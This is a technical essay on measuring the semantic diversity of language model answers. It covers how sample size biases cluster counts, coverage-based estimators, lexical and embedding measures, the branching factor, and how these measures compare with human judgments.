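The single-cluster rate for Mistral-7B is high with both embedding models, and Liu argues that each result supports the other. But the two models' cluster counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.033. Liu sees this as a strength, reasoning that the counts would have correlated more if the models shared a bias, and therefore treats the agreement on the overall rate as an independent replication.

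The two embedding models grouped the same ten answers to each of 50 questions. If both could tell which answers mean the same thing, they should mostly agree on which questions have one cluster and which have several. A correlation near zero suggests that at least one of them mostly groups answers by something other than meaning.

With 50 questions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.25 and 0.31. Most of the cluster counts were 1, which also leaves little variation to correlate. One embedding model found a single cluster for 39 questions and the other for 46, so both would find a single cluster for about 36 questions even if their results were unrelated. The high overall rates therefore don't show that the embedding models agree about any particular question.

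With all of Liu's methods, post-trained models sometimes give ten answers that fall into a single cluster. But this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the rate on 200 questions ranges from 6% to 71.5% depending on the method. The disagreement matters in practice because Liu advises developers to sample ten answers per question and to distrust sampling-based uncertainty estimates if the single-cluster rate exceeds 5%. Mistral-7B's rate is well below that threshold when answers are clustered by character overlap, and far above it with either embedding model.

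## How many samples the count needs

Even a perfect entailment model with a perfect joining rule would produce a count that depends on how many answers a researcher draws. Premise 4 is that a small sample represents the model's distribution. But ten answers can form at most ten clusters, and they usually miss some of the meanings that the model gives only occasionally. A meaning with probability *p*ᵢ appears at least once in *n* draws with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, so the average count is

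E[*K*] = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ].

Suppose a base model has 50 equally likely meanings for a prompt, and its post-trained version has 3. With perfect clustering, ten samples contain an average of 9.15 distinct meanings for the base model and 2.95 for the post-trained one. The base model has 16.7 times as many meanings, but its average count is only 3.1 times as high. This table gives the average counts for larger samples, also with perfect clustering.

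| Equally likely meanings | 10 answers | 50 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10.00 |
| 50 | 9.15 | 31.8 | 43.4 |
| 500 | 9.91 | 47.6 | 90.7 |

Small samples tend to understate a base model's lead in diversity. With 50 answers, the model with 50 meanings produces 10.6 times as many distinct meanings as the model with 3. With 100 answers, it produces 14.5 times as many.

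When some meanings are likelier than others, it takes far fewer meanings for ten draws to miss one. McCabe and colleagues consider a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings distributed this way, ten draws miss one on average.

### Base models near the ceiling

With ten answers, a model with 500 meanings scores only 0.76 clusters higher than a model with 50. A study with hundreds of prompts could detect that gap if the clustering were perfect. But if the NLI model wrongly matched 2% of pairs, the first-member rule would sort ten different answers into about 9.2 clusters on average. A model that never repeated itself would then look like one with 50 meanings, so ten answers can't rank base models that score this high.

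The number of samples also limits the ratios in published work. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) drew ten outputs per prompt and found 3.15 times as many clusters for the base version of Llama-3-8B as for the aligned one. If the base model's count was close to the maximum of ten, the ratio could hardly have been much larger, even if the model could produce many more meanings.

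The entropy estimated from ten answers also can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if the model has 50 equally likely meanings, which have a true entropy of 3.91 nats.

A small sample biases the single-cluster rate in the other direction, making prompts look more uniform than they are. If a model gives a second meaning 10% of the time, ten draws will still all agree 35% of the time. After ten matching answers, the 95% upper limit on the share of other meanings is 26%, and lowering it to 3% takes about 100 matching answers. Using character overlap, Liu reports a rate of 46% with three answers per question and 40% with ten. The small drop suggests that most questions with a single cluster at three answers have one very dominant answer. However, Liu's linking rule may also have kept the rate up, since an extra answer can connect two previously separate clusters.

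### Can the order flip?

A small sample doesn't always favor the less varied model. Suppose a base model has ten equally likely meanings, while a post-trained one gives the same answer 91% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 90 rare meanings. In ten draws, the base model averages 6.5 clusters and the post-trained model 1.9. The post-trained model overtakes the base model after about 105 draws because it has 91 meanings in all.

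In this example, which model is more diverse depends on what the researcher wants to know. The average count in ten draws is a good estimate of how many different replies a user would see in ten tries. It is biased only as an estimate of the size of the model's repertoire. For most users, the post-trained model has collapsed, even though its repertoire is larger.

A statistic based on pairs is less sensitive to sample size. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) sampled 32 programs per problem and at first divided the number of distinct clusters by the number of programs. This worked when every model had the same number of programs, but keeping only the valid ones left groups of different sizes, and larger groups scored lower. For example, a model with three equally likely meanings scores about 0.29 with ten answers and 0.10 with thirty. The study therefore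 used the share of pairs that differ for the valid programs.

If answers are drawn independently, the expected share of pairs that differ in meaning is the same at any sample size. It is 0.98 for 50 equally likely meanings and 0.67 for three, so the chances that a pair matches are 0.02 and 0.33. The ratio of those chances is 16.7, which is also the true ratio of 50 meanings to three. Ten answers to one prompt give only 45 pairs, too few to measure a probability of 0.02, but ten answers to each of 200 prompts give 9,000. One drawback is that rare meanings barely affect the result. The measure is also sensitive to false merges. If the NLI model wrongly matched 2% of the differing pairs, the base model's match probability would almost double, from 0.02 to about 0.04.

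### Estimating the meanings that didn't appear

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate the number of species from a limited sample. Their main clue is the number of singletons, species that appear only once, because a sample with many singletons has probably missed many other species.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the underlying formula during wartime codebreaking. If *f*₁ is the number of clusters with one answer, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

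*C* = 1 − *f*₁/*n*.

Coverage here means the total probability of the meanings already seen, and *f*₁/*n* estimates the chance that the next answer will be new. To see why, treat each answer in turn as if it had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other answer shared its meaning. McCabe and colleagues turn coverage into an estimate of the total number of meanings:

*S*_GT = *K*/*C* = *Kn*/(*n* − *f*₁).

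Suppose ten answers form clusters of 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. There are six clusters and four singletons, so the estimated coverage is 0.6 and the estimated number of meanings is 10.

Dividing by coverage assumes that the unseen meanings are about as likely as the seen ones. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) defines coverage as a share of probability, whereas the earlier paper describes it as the fraction of all meanings observed. These two quantities can differ widely. In the example with 90 rare meanings, ten draws might give clusters of 9 and 1, which leads to an estimate of 2.2 meanings when there are actually 91.

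The Chao–Shen estimator corrects the entropy. It multiplies each cluster's share *p*ₖ by the coverage, to leave room for what the sample missed, then divides each term by the chance that such a meaning would appear at all:

*H*_CS = −Σₖ *Cp*ₖ ln(*Cp*ₖ) / [1 − (1 − *Cp*ₖ)ⁿ].

In the example, a singleton's share falls from 0.10 to 0.06. A meaning that rare appears in only 46% of samples of ten, so its term gets a little more than double weight to account for similarly rare meanings that didn't appear. The entropy rises from 1.61 to 2.18 nats, and the effective number of clusters rises from 5.0 to 8.9.

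Both formulas fail when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues' hybrid estimator handles this case with the continuous count *U* of Lin and colleagues:

*S*_hybrid = *U* if *f*₁ = *n*, and otherwise the larger of *S*_GT and *U*.

The hybrid entropy uses the Chao–Shen formula with *K*/*S*_hybrid in place of *C*. In the example, if *U* were 5.5, the hybrid would keep the Good–Turing estimate of 10 and the entropy of 2.18.

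This makes the formula usable at the ceiling but doesn't remove it. *U* can't exceed the number of answers, so a prompt with ten different answers gets an estimate of at most ten meanings. Its hybrid entropy is about 3.5 nats for any *U* between 6 and 10, whether the model can produce 50 meanings or 5,000. McCabe and Huang cite a theoretical result that ten samples can reliably estimate the number of classes only up to about 35.

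### Tests against 100 answers

McCabe and colleagues tested the entropy estimators on five post-trained models and four sets of questions. A model's true entropy is unknown, so they used semantic entropy from 100 answers, weighted by the model's own probabilities, as the reference. They then compared each estimator's result from ten answers with this reference. These are some of the mean squared errors.

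| Questions and model | Uncorrected | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Phi-3.5 | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Several right answers, Gemma-3-12B | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Several right answers, Phi-3.5 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), Mistral-7B | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations. A squared error of 2.04 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 nats, and 0.73 to about 0.85 nats. Even the smaller miss is large, since ten answers can yield at most 2.30 nats. On these figures the estimator reduces the bias but does not remove it, although *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as correcting the bias.

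The corrections can also overestimate entropy. For three questions, Gemma-3-12B gave only two meanings in 100 answers, but the rarer one appeared among the first ten, and the hybrid entropy was roughly ten times too high. If a second meaning has a probability of 1%, the true entropy is 0.06 nats. If that meaning appears once in ten samples, the estimate is 0.33 nats without correction and 0.53 with it.

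McCabe and Huang compared estimators on simulated data, where the true entropy is known. When there were more than ten equally likely classes, the typical error from ten samples was 1.39 without correction, 0.73 with Chao–Shen and 0.49 with their new estimator, which searches for a missing share consistent with the sample. Chao–Shen had little bias in these cases, but its estimates varied a lot from sample to sample.

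The gains look smaller for the cluster count itself. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared estimates from small samples with the number of clusters among 100 answers, using five sets of factual questions. With ten answers, the plain count was off by 3.65 clusters on average, Good–Turing by 3.30, the hybrid by 3.06 and their own estimator by 3.01. With 25 answers, the plain count was off by 2.66, so in this test drawing 15 more answers reduced the error more than any of the corrections did.

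Neither study of language models' answers establishes how many samples a base model needs. McCabe and colleagues tested no base models, and Pan and colleagues pooled one, OPT-6.7B, with three post-trained models. If a model's answers have hundreds of meanings, even 100 answers can't cover them all and are an incomplete reference. Both studies also used an NLI model for both the estimates and the reference, so they couldn't test the effect of wrong clusters.

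### When false splits look like rare meanings

The corrections treat every singleton as evidence of unseen meanings, but a false split often produces a singleton too. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing, but the NLI model wrongly puts three of them in clusters of their own, giving clusters of 7, 1, 1 and 1. The correct count is 1, but the plain count is 4 and the Good–Turing estimate is 5.7. The hybrid can't fix this because it never goes below the Good–Turing estimate unless all the answers are singletons. If one training stage produces more false splits than the other, whether from incoherent text or long refusals, the correction will usually increase the resulting difference in counts.

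Microbiologists have the same problem because DNA sequencing errors look like new species. *Alignment and clustering of phylogenetic markers* compared many ways of clustering one set of sequences. Chao1, a standard estimate based on singletons, gave 67 species under the true clustering and between 84 and 466 under the computed clusterings.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, discard the observed number of singletons and estimate it from the numbers of species seen two, three and four times. Ten answers are far too few for this method, since one cluster of each size would take up nine of them. Deleting the singletons doesn't work either, because the Good–Turing formula would then estimate coverage at 100%. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, also warn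 that Chao1 becomes meaningless when software has removed singletons from the data. A researcher with a few hundred singletons can instead read them, or compare each one again with every member of the other clusters.

### What to report

The choice of prompts is the most basic source of uncertainty. A researcher can estimate this uncertainty by resampling the prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's results for both models together, and recomputing the difference between the models many times. For a single-cluster rate of 28.5% on 200 prompts, the 95% margin is about six percentage points either way. Adding prompts narrows this interval but does not remove the small-sample bias.

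Repeatedly drawing new sets of answers from the model shows how much the count for one prompt varies by chance. Resampling the same ten answers with replacement tends to lower the count because it produces duplicates, so ten answers with different meanings would form only 6.5 clusters on average.

The count should also appear as a function of sample size. This needs only one large sample per prompt, because the average count in a random subset of *m* answers is

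Σₖ [1 − (*n* − *n*ₖ choose *m*)/(*n* choose *m*)].

If ten answers form clusters of 6, 3 and 1, a random subset of five contains 2.42 clusters on average. If the full sample of *n* answers is put in random order, the last answer adds *f*₁/*n* clusters on average, where *f*₁ is the number of clusters with only one answer. This is also the Good–Turing estimate of the share of the model's answers that belong to clusters missing from the sample. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) plots two other diversity measures against the number of outputs, with 95% bootstrap intervals.

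Models can also be compared at equal coverage. *What and Whose Knowledge?* points out that equal sample sizes can overestimate the diversity of the less diverse model relative to the other, and reduces every sample to the lowest coverage that any model reached on the topic. That study had many claims per topic to work with, but in the example with 50 and 3 meanings, the post-trained model's sample can't be reduced far enough. Ten draws from the base model cover 18% of its distribution, while even a single draw from the post-trained model covers 33%. The researcher would instead have to draw about 200 answers from the base model to match the 98% that ten draws cover for the post-trained model. The average counts would then be 49.1 and 2.95, which give the true ratio of 16.7.

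If the number of clusters levels off as more answers are sampled, this suggests that the sample contains most of the meanings the clustering method can distinguish. If the number is still climbing at 100 answers, the model may be producing many rare meanings, or the classifier may be separating answers over trivial details. Someone has to read the clusters that contain only one answer to find out which.

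## How lexical and embedding measures differ from the cluster count

Many studies measure diversity by counting repeated words, averaging the distances between embeddings or using the model's token probabilities, rather than by sorting answers into clusters. They often report several of these measures together. The measures capture different properties, so one can fall after post-training while another rises.

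### Words and phrases

The simplest measure, distinct-*n*, pools all the answers to a prompt and looks at their *n*-grams, which are sequences of *n* words or tokens. If the pool contains *C* *n*-grams, of which *N* are different, then

distinct-*n* = *N*/*C*.

As Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, show, this score falls as texts get longer, even if the words come from the same distribution. Each extra word adds one to *C* but adds to *N* only if it is new. Researchers who used the ratio to study children's speech in the 1940s had the same problem. The expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) divides *N* by the number of different *n*-grams that *C* random draws would produce if all *V* items in the vocabulary were equally likely:

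EAD = *N* / (*V* [1 − ((*V* − 1)/*V*)^*C*]).

EAD still depends on length when it is computed on ten answers to one prompt, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, 1,000 random draws produce about 984 different ones, so EAD differs from distinct-1 by less than 2%. Real text repeats words such as "the" far sooner than random draws would, which the correction does not account for. For longer *n*-grams, Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, raises the vocabulary size to the power *n*, and the correction almost disappears. Even in large collections, Liu and colleagues found that EAD fell with length on Twitter posts, though it held steady on film subtitles.

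Other lexical measures compare the answers with each other. Self-BLEU scores each answer by the short word sequences it shares with the rest, then averages the scores:

Self-BLEU = (1/*n*) Σᵢ BLEU(*y*ᵢ, all the other answers).

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, use a measure called L-uniqueness, the share of an answer's words that are not part of any sequence of *L* words found in another answer. They average it over values of *L* from 5 to 12. An answer with fewer than *L* words counts as entirely unique, so ten copies of "Nairobi" would get the highest possible diversity score. This rarely affects their data, where most answers have more than 100 tokens, but it makes the measure unsuitable for short factual answers.

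Compression can also detect repetition. A researcher joins the answers into one file, compresses it with a program such as gzip and divides the original size by the compressed size. Repeated phrases take up little space once compressed, so a high ratio means low diversity. The ratio also rises, and distinct-*n* falls, when a single answer repeats itself, although such repetition does not affect variety between answers.

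### Distances between embeddings

Let the vector **e**ᵢ be the embedding of answer *i*. The usual measure is the mean embedding distance over all pairs:

*D* = [2/(*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ over *i* < *j* of [1 − cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ)].

This average flattens out as variety grows. If answers with the same meaning were at distance 0 and all others at distance 1, the expected distance would be 0.50 for two equally likely meanings, 0.90 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that keeps growing. They put the similarities between all pairs of answers in a matrix *K*, with 1 for each answer's similarity to itself, and find the eigenvalues λᵢ of *K*/*n*:

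Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all the answers are identical, to *n*, when they have nothing in common. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the answers form clean clusters, the nonzero eigenvalues are the clusters' shares of the answers. The score then equals the effective number of clusters, which is 2.45 for ten answers split 6, 3 and 1. Lin and colleagues' continuous count also uses eigenvalues but would be 3 for this split, because it ignores cluster sizes. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the score to a family of measures that differ in how heavily they weight rare items.

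With real embeddings, the Vendi score is hard to read as a number of answers because it depends on the embedding model. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports that random pairs of comments have an average cosine similarity of 0.111 with mpnet, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa. If every pair among ten comments had exactly the average similarity, their Vendi score would be 9.6 with mpnet, 5.1 with BGE and 1.5 with DeBERTa. A score of 1.5 could therefore describe ten unrelated comments. Comparing a base model with its assistant is only meaningful if both are scored with the same embedding model.

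### The branching factor

Yang and Holtzman's branching factor doesn't compare answers at all. It estimates how many next tokens the model seriously considers at each step. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, sample *M* answers and compute the entropy *H*ₜ of the next-token distribution at every position *t*. They average the entropies over each answer's tokens, then over the answers:

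*B* = exp[(1/*M*) Σᵢ (1/|*y*ᵢ|) Σₜ *H*ₜ],

where |*y*ᵢ| is the length of answer *i* in tokens. For long answers they use a cheaper estimate that replaces the entropies with the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens. The two estimates converge as answers get longer.

With 50 samples per prompt, the branching factor was about 12 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and about 1.2 for the post-trained version. Over 100 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 still corresponds to 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, equally likely texts. The branching factor is the same whether those texts are all paraphrases of one answer or include many different answers.

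Yang gives two examples to show that the branching factor can differ from the diversity between samples. In the first, a model chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues in almost the same way. The branching factor at that step is 2, but the answers hardly differ. In the second, the model picks one token 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare token leads to a very different text. The branching factor is close to 1, but Yang counts this as high diversity between samples. This example is less convincing, because ten samples would miss the rare token about 90% of the time. On real tasks, Yang found no consistent correlation between the branching factor and distinct-*n*. The correlation was strongly positive for some combinations of model and task and strongly negative for others.

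### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model answers the question "Is it safe to eat watermelon seeds?" four times:

- A: "The seeds are safe to eat."
- B: "Eating the seeds isn't dangerous."
- C: "The seeds are not safe to eat."
- D: "The seeds are safe to eat and contain some magnesium."

Answer B paraphrases A, C denies it, and D adds a detail. In the next table, word distance is one minus the fraction of the two answers' distinct words that appear in both. The embedding distances are invented, but their order is typical. The last column assumes that the NLI model makes no mistakes.

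| Pair | Word distance | Embedding distance (illustrative) | Entailment clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (paraphrase) | 0.78 | 0.12 | Same |
| A and C (denial) | 0.14 | 0.10 | Different |
| A and D (added detail) | 0.40 | 0.15 | Different |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.16 | Different |
| B and D | 0.85 | 0.20 | Different |
| C and D | 0.45 | 0.20 | Different |
| All four answers | Mean 0.57 | Mean 0.155 | 3 clusters |

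Word distance gets the two most important pairs backwards, placing the paraphrase pair far apart and the denial pair close together. Embedding distance places the paraphrase pair close together, but the denial pair slightly closer. Entailment clustering correctly puts the paraphrase pair in one cluster and splits the denial pair, but it separates D from A just as completely as it separates C from A.

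If post-training stopped the model from contradicting itself, so that its third answer repeated A, the cluster count would fall from 3 to 2. The mean word distance would fall only from 0.57 to 0.53, and the mean embedding distance from 0.155 to 0.123. Neither average would show that the model had dropped a false and possibly alarming answer.

### A decision or a grade

Clustering treats each pair of answers as either equivalent or not, while distance measures score how far apart they are. A count of three clusters is easy to understand and to check by reading the answers in each one. But a pair that narrowly misses the cut-off counts the same as two unrelated texts, so the count can't show that answers are becoming more similar until some of them merge into one cluster.

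An average pairwise distance needs no cut-off and reflects small shifts, but very different sets of answers can have the same average. Suppose ten answers form two groups of five, with identical answers inside each group and a distance of 0.36 between the groups. A user would see only two distinct answers, and the mean distance would be 0.20. The mean would also be 0.20 if all ten answers differed and every pair were 0.20 apart.

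*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using three components of diversity: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). The cluster count measures only variety, while semantic entropy combines variety and balance. Neither measures disparity, so three different recipes for tomato soup count as much as recipes for a soup, a cake and a curry. Embedding measures can reflect all three components, but then a lower score doesn't show which one fell.

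Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on series of datasets in which only one component changed. Mean pairwise distance was the most widely used measure, but several others ordered the datasets more reliably, and graph entropy did best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so this ranking of measures may not hold for ten answers to a prompt. They also found that a measure's name does not reliably indicate what a paper computed. "Remote-Clique", for example, is the sum of the pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another.

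### Why a denial looks similar

A sentence and its denial share a topic and nearly all their words. Developers often train embedding models for search, where both sentences are relevant to the same query, so the training does little to separate their embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which have a high cosine similarity.

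The problem also occurs with longer answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the embedding model GTE-large to compare a reference answer with several other sentences. The language model's answer scored as most similar to the reference, and the reference's own negation came second. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness negation blindness.

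Better training can make embedding models more sensitive to negation and hedging. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* did this by fine-tuning a model on contrasting sentences written by a language model. But most diversity studies use general-purpose embedding models, and for yes-or-no questions, the distances between answers may mostly reflect differences in wording and detail.

### Longer answers

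Answer length affects embedding distance too. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the writers and topics were the same at every length. With BGE, the average similarity rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, so the average distance fell by almost 30%. With DeBERTa, similarity still varied with length after the average vector was subtracted, a common correction. It was high for short and long comments and low for those in between.

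*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that length alone does not explain why the embeddings of longer texts crowd together. Many embedding models average the vectors of a text's tokens, and an average over several topics loses what is distinctive about each. Lengthening texts by joining random sentences made their embeddings crowd together much more sharply than repeating the same sentence did. Two long answers that both cover causes, risks and advice may therefore have similar embeddings even if their advice differs.

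Another reason the branching factor often falls with length is that a model's own earlier words make the next ones easier to predict. When Yang replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then generally declined again as the model continued. This happened with both base and post-trained models, so a comparison between them should use the same number of tokens from each.

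Longer answers usually raise the cluster count under strict entailment clustering, because they contain more details that can differ. If post-training made answers longer without changing their main points, distinct-*n*, embedding distance and the branching factor would all tend to fall while the cluster count rose. Agreement among the first three measures would then be weak evidence of collapse, because length alone could explain it.

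### Agreement between the measures

Chen and colleagues compared 1-to-5 scores from a language model judge (Gemini 3 Flash), embedding distance and L-uniqueness on the same answers. They used 60 combinations of three post-trained models, four sets of prompts and five ways of sampling, with 5,809 sets of ten answers in total. They measured the diversity of each set and the novelty of each answer, meaning how much it differs from the answers the same model gives with ordinary sampling.

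The first column of figures in this table gives Spearman's ρ between two measures' averages for the 60 combinations. The second gives Kendall's τ, which shows how similarly the two measures rank the five sampling methods. The third gives Spearman's ρ between their scores for single sets (for diversity) or single answers (for novelty), and the last gives the same correlation after removing differences between prompts.

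| Measures compared | Averages | Ranking of methods | Single sets or answers | Within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity: judge and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Diversity: judge and L-uniqueness | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Diversity: embeddings and L-uniqueness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Novelty: judge and embeddings | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Novelty: judge and L-uniqueness | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
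| Novelty: embeddings and L-uniqueness | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

A τ of 0.65 means that two measures put about eight of every ten pairs of methods in the same order. For novelty, agreement drops steeply in the last column, because the measures agree on which prompts produce unusual answers but much less on which of ten answers is the most unusual. For diversity, agreement starts out only moderate and falls less. L-uniqueness also stops being informative early, since it is near its maximum at a judge score of 2 or 3, while embedding distance keeps rising up to 5.

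Chen and colleagues argue that the disagreement isn't noise. When they split the prompts into random halves, the averages from the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher for every measure. This shows the averages are stable, but it is weak evidence about the score of any single set. In a separate check, five language models judged the same 95 sets for diversity, and their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 1 is perfect). Gemini was the most lenient and agreed least with the others. Some of the disagreement about single sets may therefore come from the judge.

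The choice of embedding model mattered less. Within a prompt, diversity scores from three embedding models correlated at 0.85 to 0.94. In *The Alignment Tax*, by contrast, cluster counts from two embedding models correlated at only 0.033. The studies used different answers, and Chen and colleagues' sampling methods produced larger differences to detect, but the clustering cut-off of 0.85 probably explains part of the gap, because two models can score pairs similarly and still place different pairs above the cut-off.

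Measures can agree on averages even when their scores on single prompts are almost uninformative. Suppose one method is truly more diverse than another by 1 point, and two measures each add independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points to every prompt's score. On single prompts, the two measures would correlate at about 0.06. Averaged over 100 prompts, each would still rank the methods correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

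Chen and colleagues didn't test entailment clustering, so their correlations aren't evidence that the cluster count is accurate, even on average. Researchers who only want to know whether post-training lowered diversity overall can use a measure that is noisy on single prompts, provided that its errors don't differ between the two models. They need evidence that the measure is accurate on individual prompts, such as a comparison with people's judgments of the same sets, if they pick out particular prompts as collapsed or use the single-cluster rate, which classifies every prompt as collapsed or not before averaging.

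## Agreement with human judgements of diversity

A diversity measure should match the judgments of people who have read the same answers. Researchers collect these judgments in several ways, and the method they choose determines which part of a measure they can test.

### Ratings, labels and groups

The cheapest way to collect human judgements of diversity is to show someone all the answers to a prompt and ask how varied they are, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings can show whether a measure ranks sets of answers correctly by diversity, but not whether a cluster count is correct, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular number of different answers.

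Researchers can also ask people whether two answers are the same or different. These labels test how well an NLI model or a language model judge matches pairs, but they don't test the rule that turns matches into clusters. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and people's labels for those pairs can be as inconsistent as a classifier's.

Only sorting gives a cluster count directly. A person sorts the answers into groups, and the researcher compares these groups with the program's. McCabe and colleagues did this with answers of a few words. Sorting ten long answers takes much more effort because the person has to keep all of them in mind.

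### Texts written to differ in content

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) used ratings and also produced sets of answers whose diversity they controlled. They then checked whether each measure reflected the differences in diversity between the sets.

For the content test, crowd workers wrote five answers to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. The same workers then chose one of their answers and reworded it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies much in content. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the first set included "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", while the second included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

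The prompts came from three tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment and continuing a three-word opening. Each task had 200 sets, and ten other workers rated the diversity of each one. This table gives Spearman's correlation between each measure and the type of set.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-*n* | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
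| Model trained to score sentence similarity | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| People's ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Because there are only two types of set, a measure without ties would score about 0.87 if it separated them perfectly. People came close to this maximum on story endings. Their score of 0.63 on replies means that they rated a set with varied content above a reworded one about 86% of the time, compared with 84% for embeddings and 70% for distinct-*n*. People did better than every automatic measure on all three tasks, but only slightly better than embeddings on replies.

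Tevet and Berant also had language models write answers at different temperatures, and here the order reversed. On replies, distinct-*n* correlated more strongly with temperature (0.89) than people's ratings did (0.81). They conclude that temperature mostly changes wording. Validating a measure by checking that it rises with temperature therefore tends to favor measures of wording.

The content test is easy for entailment clustering to pass. A correct method should find about five clusters in the first kind of set and one in the second, but a method could pass without being able to tell three meanings from two. Studies of post-training often need to detect differences of this kind.

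### NLI scores on the same data

In 2022, Stasaski and Hearst tested their NLI diversity score on the Reddit replies. On the content test, the score had a correlation of 0.63 with people's average ratings, and a version weighted by the NLI model's confidence had a correlation of 0.64. The two scores' correlations with the type of set were 0.59 and 0.62, compared with 0.59 for sentence embeddings and 0.63 for people. The confidence intervals overlapped, so these results don't show that any of the four is better.

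These correlations are for a score computed from pairs of short replies, not for clusters. Clustering uses only the entailment labels, and the number of entailment labels correlated at −0.65 with people's ratings, as strongly as the full score did. Another published figure contradicts this correlation, which would otherwise be encouraging for clustering.

Neutral NLI Diversity adds 1 for each contradiction or neutral label and subtracts 1 for each entailment. Five replies always produce 20 labels, so the score equals 20 minus twice the number of entailments and must rank the sets in the reverse order of the entailment count. The entailment count's correlation with people's ratings is −0.65, so the score's should be 0.65, but the reported figure is 0.40. The two correlations in the temperature test should also differ only in sign, but they are 0.69 for the score and −0.48 for the entailment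 count. At least one figure in each pair must come from a different calculation than the one the paper describes.

Entailment labels alone are about as informative about people's ratings as the full score if 0.65 is right, but if 0.40 is right, clustering loses important information by treating neutral and contradictory pairs alike. Both figures count entailment in one direction, whereas clustering requires it in both.

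Han, Kim and Chang (2022), in *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation*, compared a cluster-based measure with people's judgments. They grouped the replies in a training set into 20 clusters by their embeddings, assigned each new reply to a cluster and computed the entropy of the assignments. Across eight combinations of chatbot and sampling method, this entropy had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with people's judgments, compared with 0.35 for distinct-3. With only eight data points, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 correlation runs from about 0.25 to 0.96. The measure takes one reply from each of many conversations, so it captures variety across prompts. Han and colleagues left out the NLI diversity score because it compares replies to the same prompt.

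### Telling a judge which differences matter

For the April 2026 version of their paper, Jain and colleagues had 22 annotators label 105 pairs of answers as the same or different. The pairs covered seven of the paper's eight task types, with 15 pairs for each. Half of the annotators decided whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different. The other half also saw a definition of what counts as different for that task type.

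The next table compares several measures with the majority vote of the annotators who saw no definition. Each language model judge received the definition for the type of task.

| Measure | All 105 pairs | Many right answers | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NoveltyBench classifier | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
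| GPT-4o as judge | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

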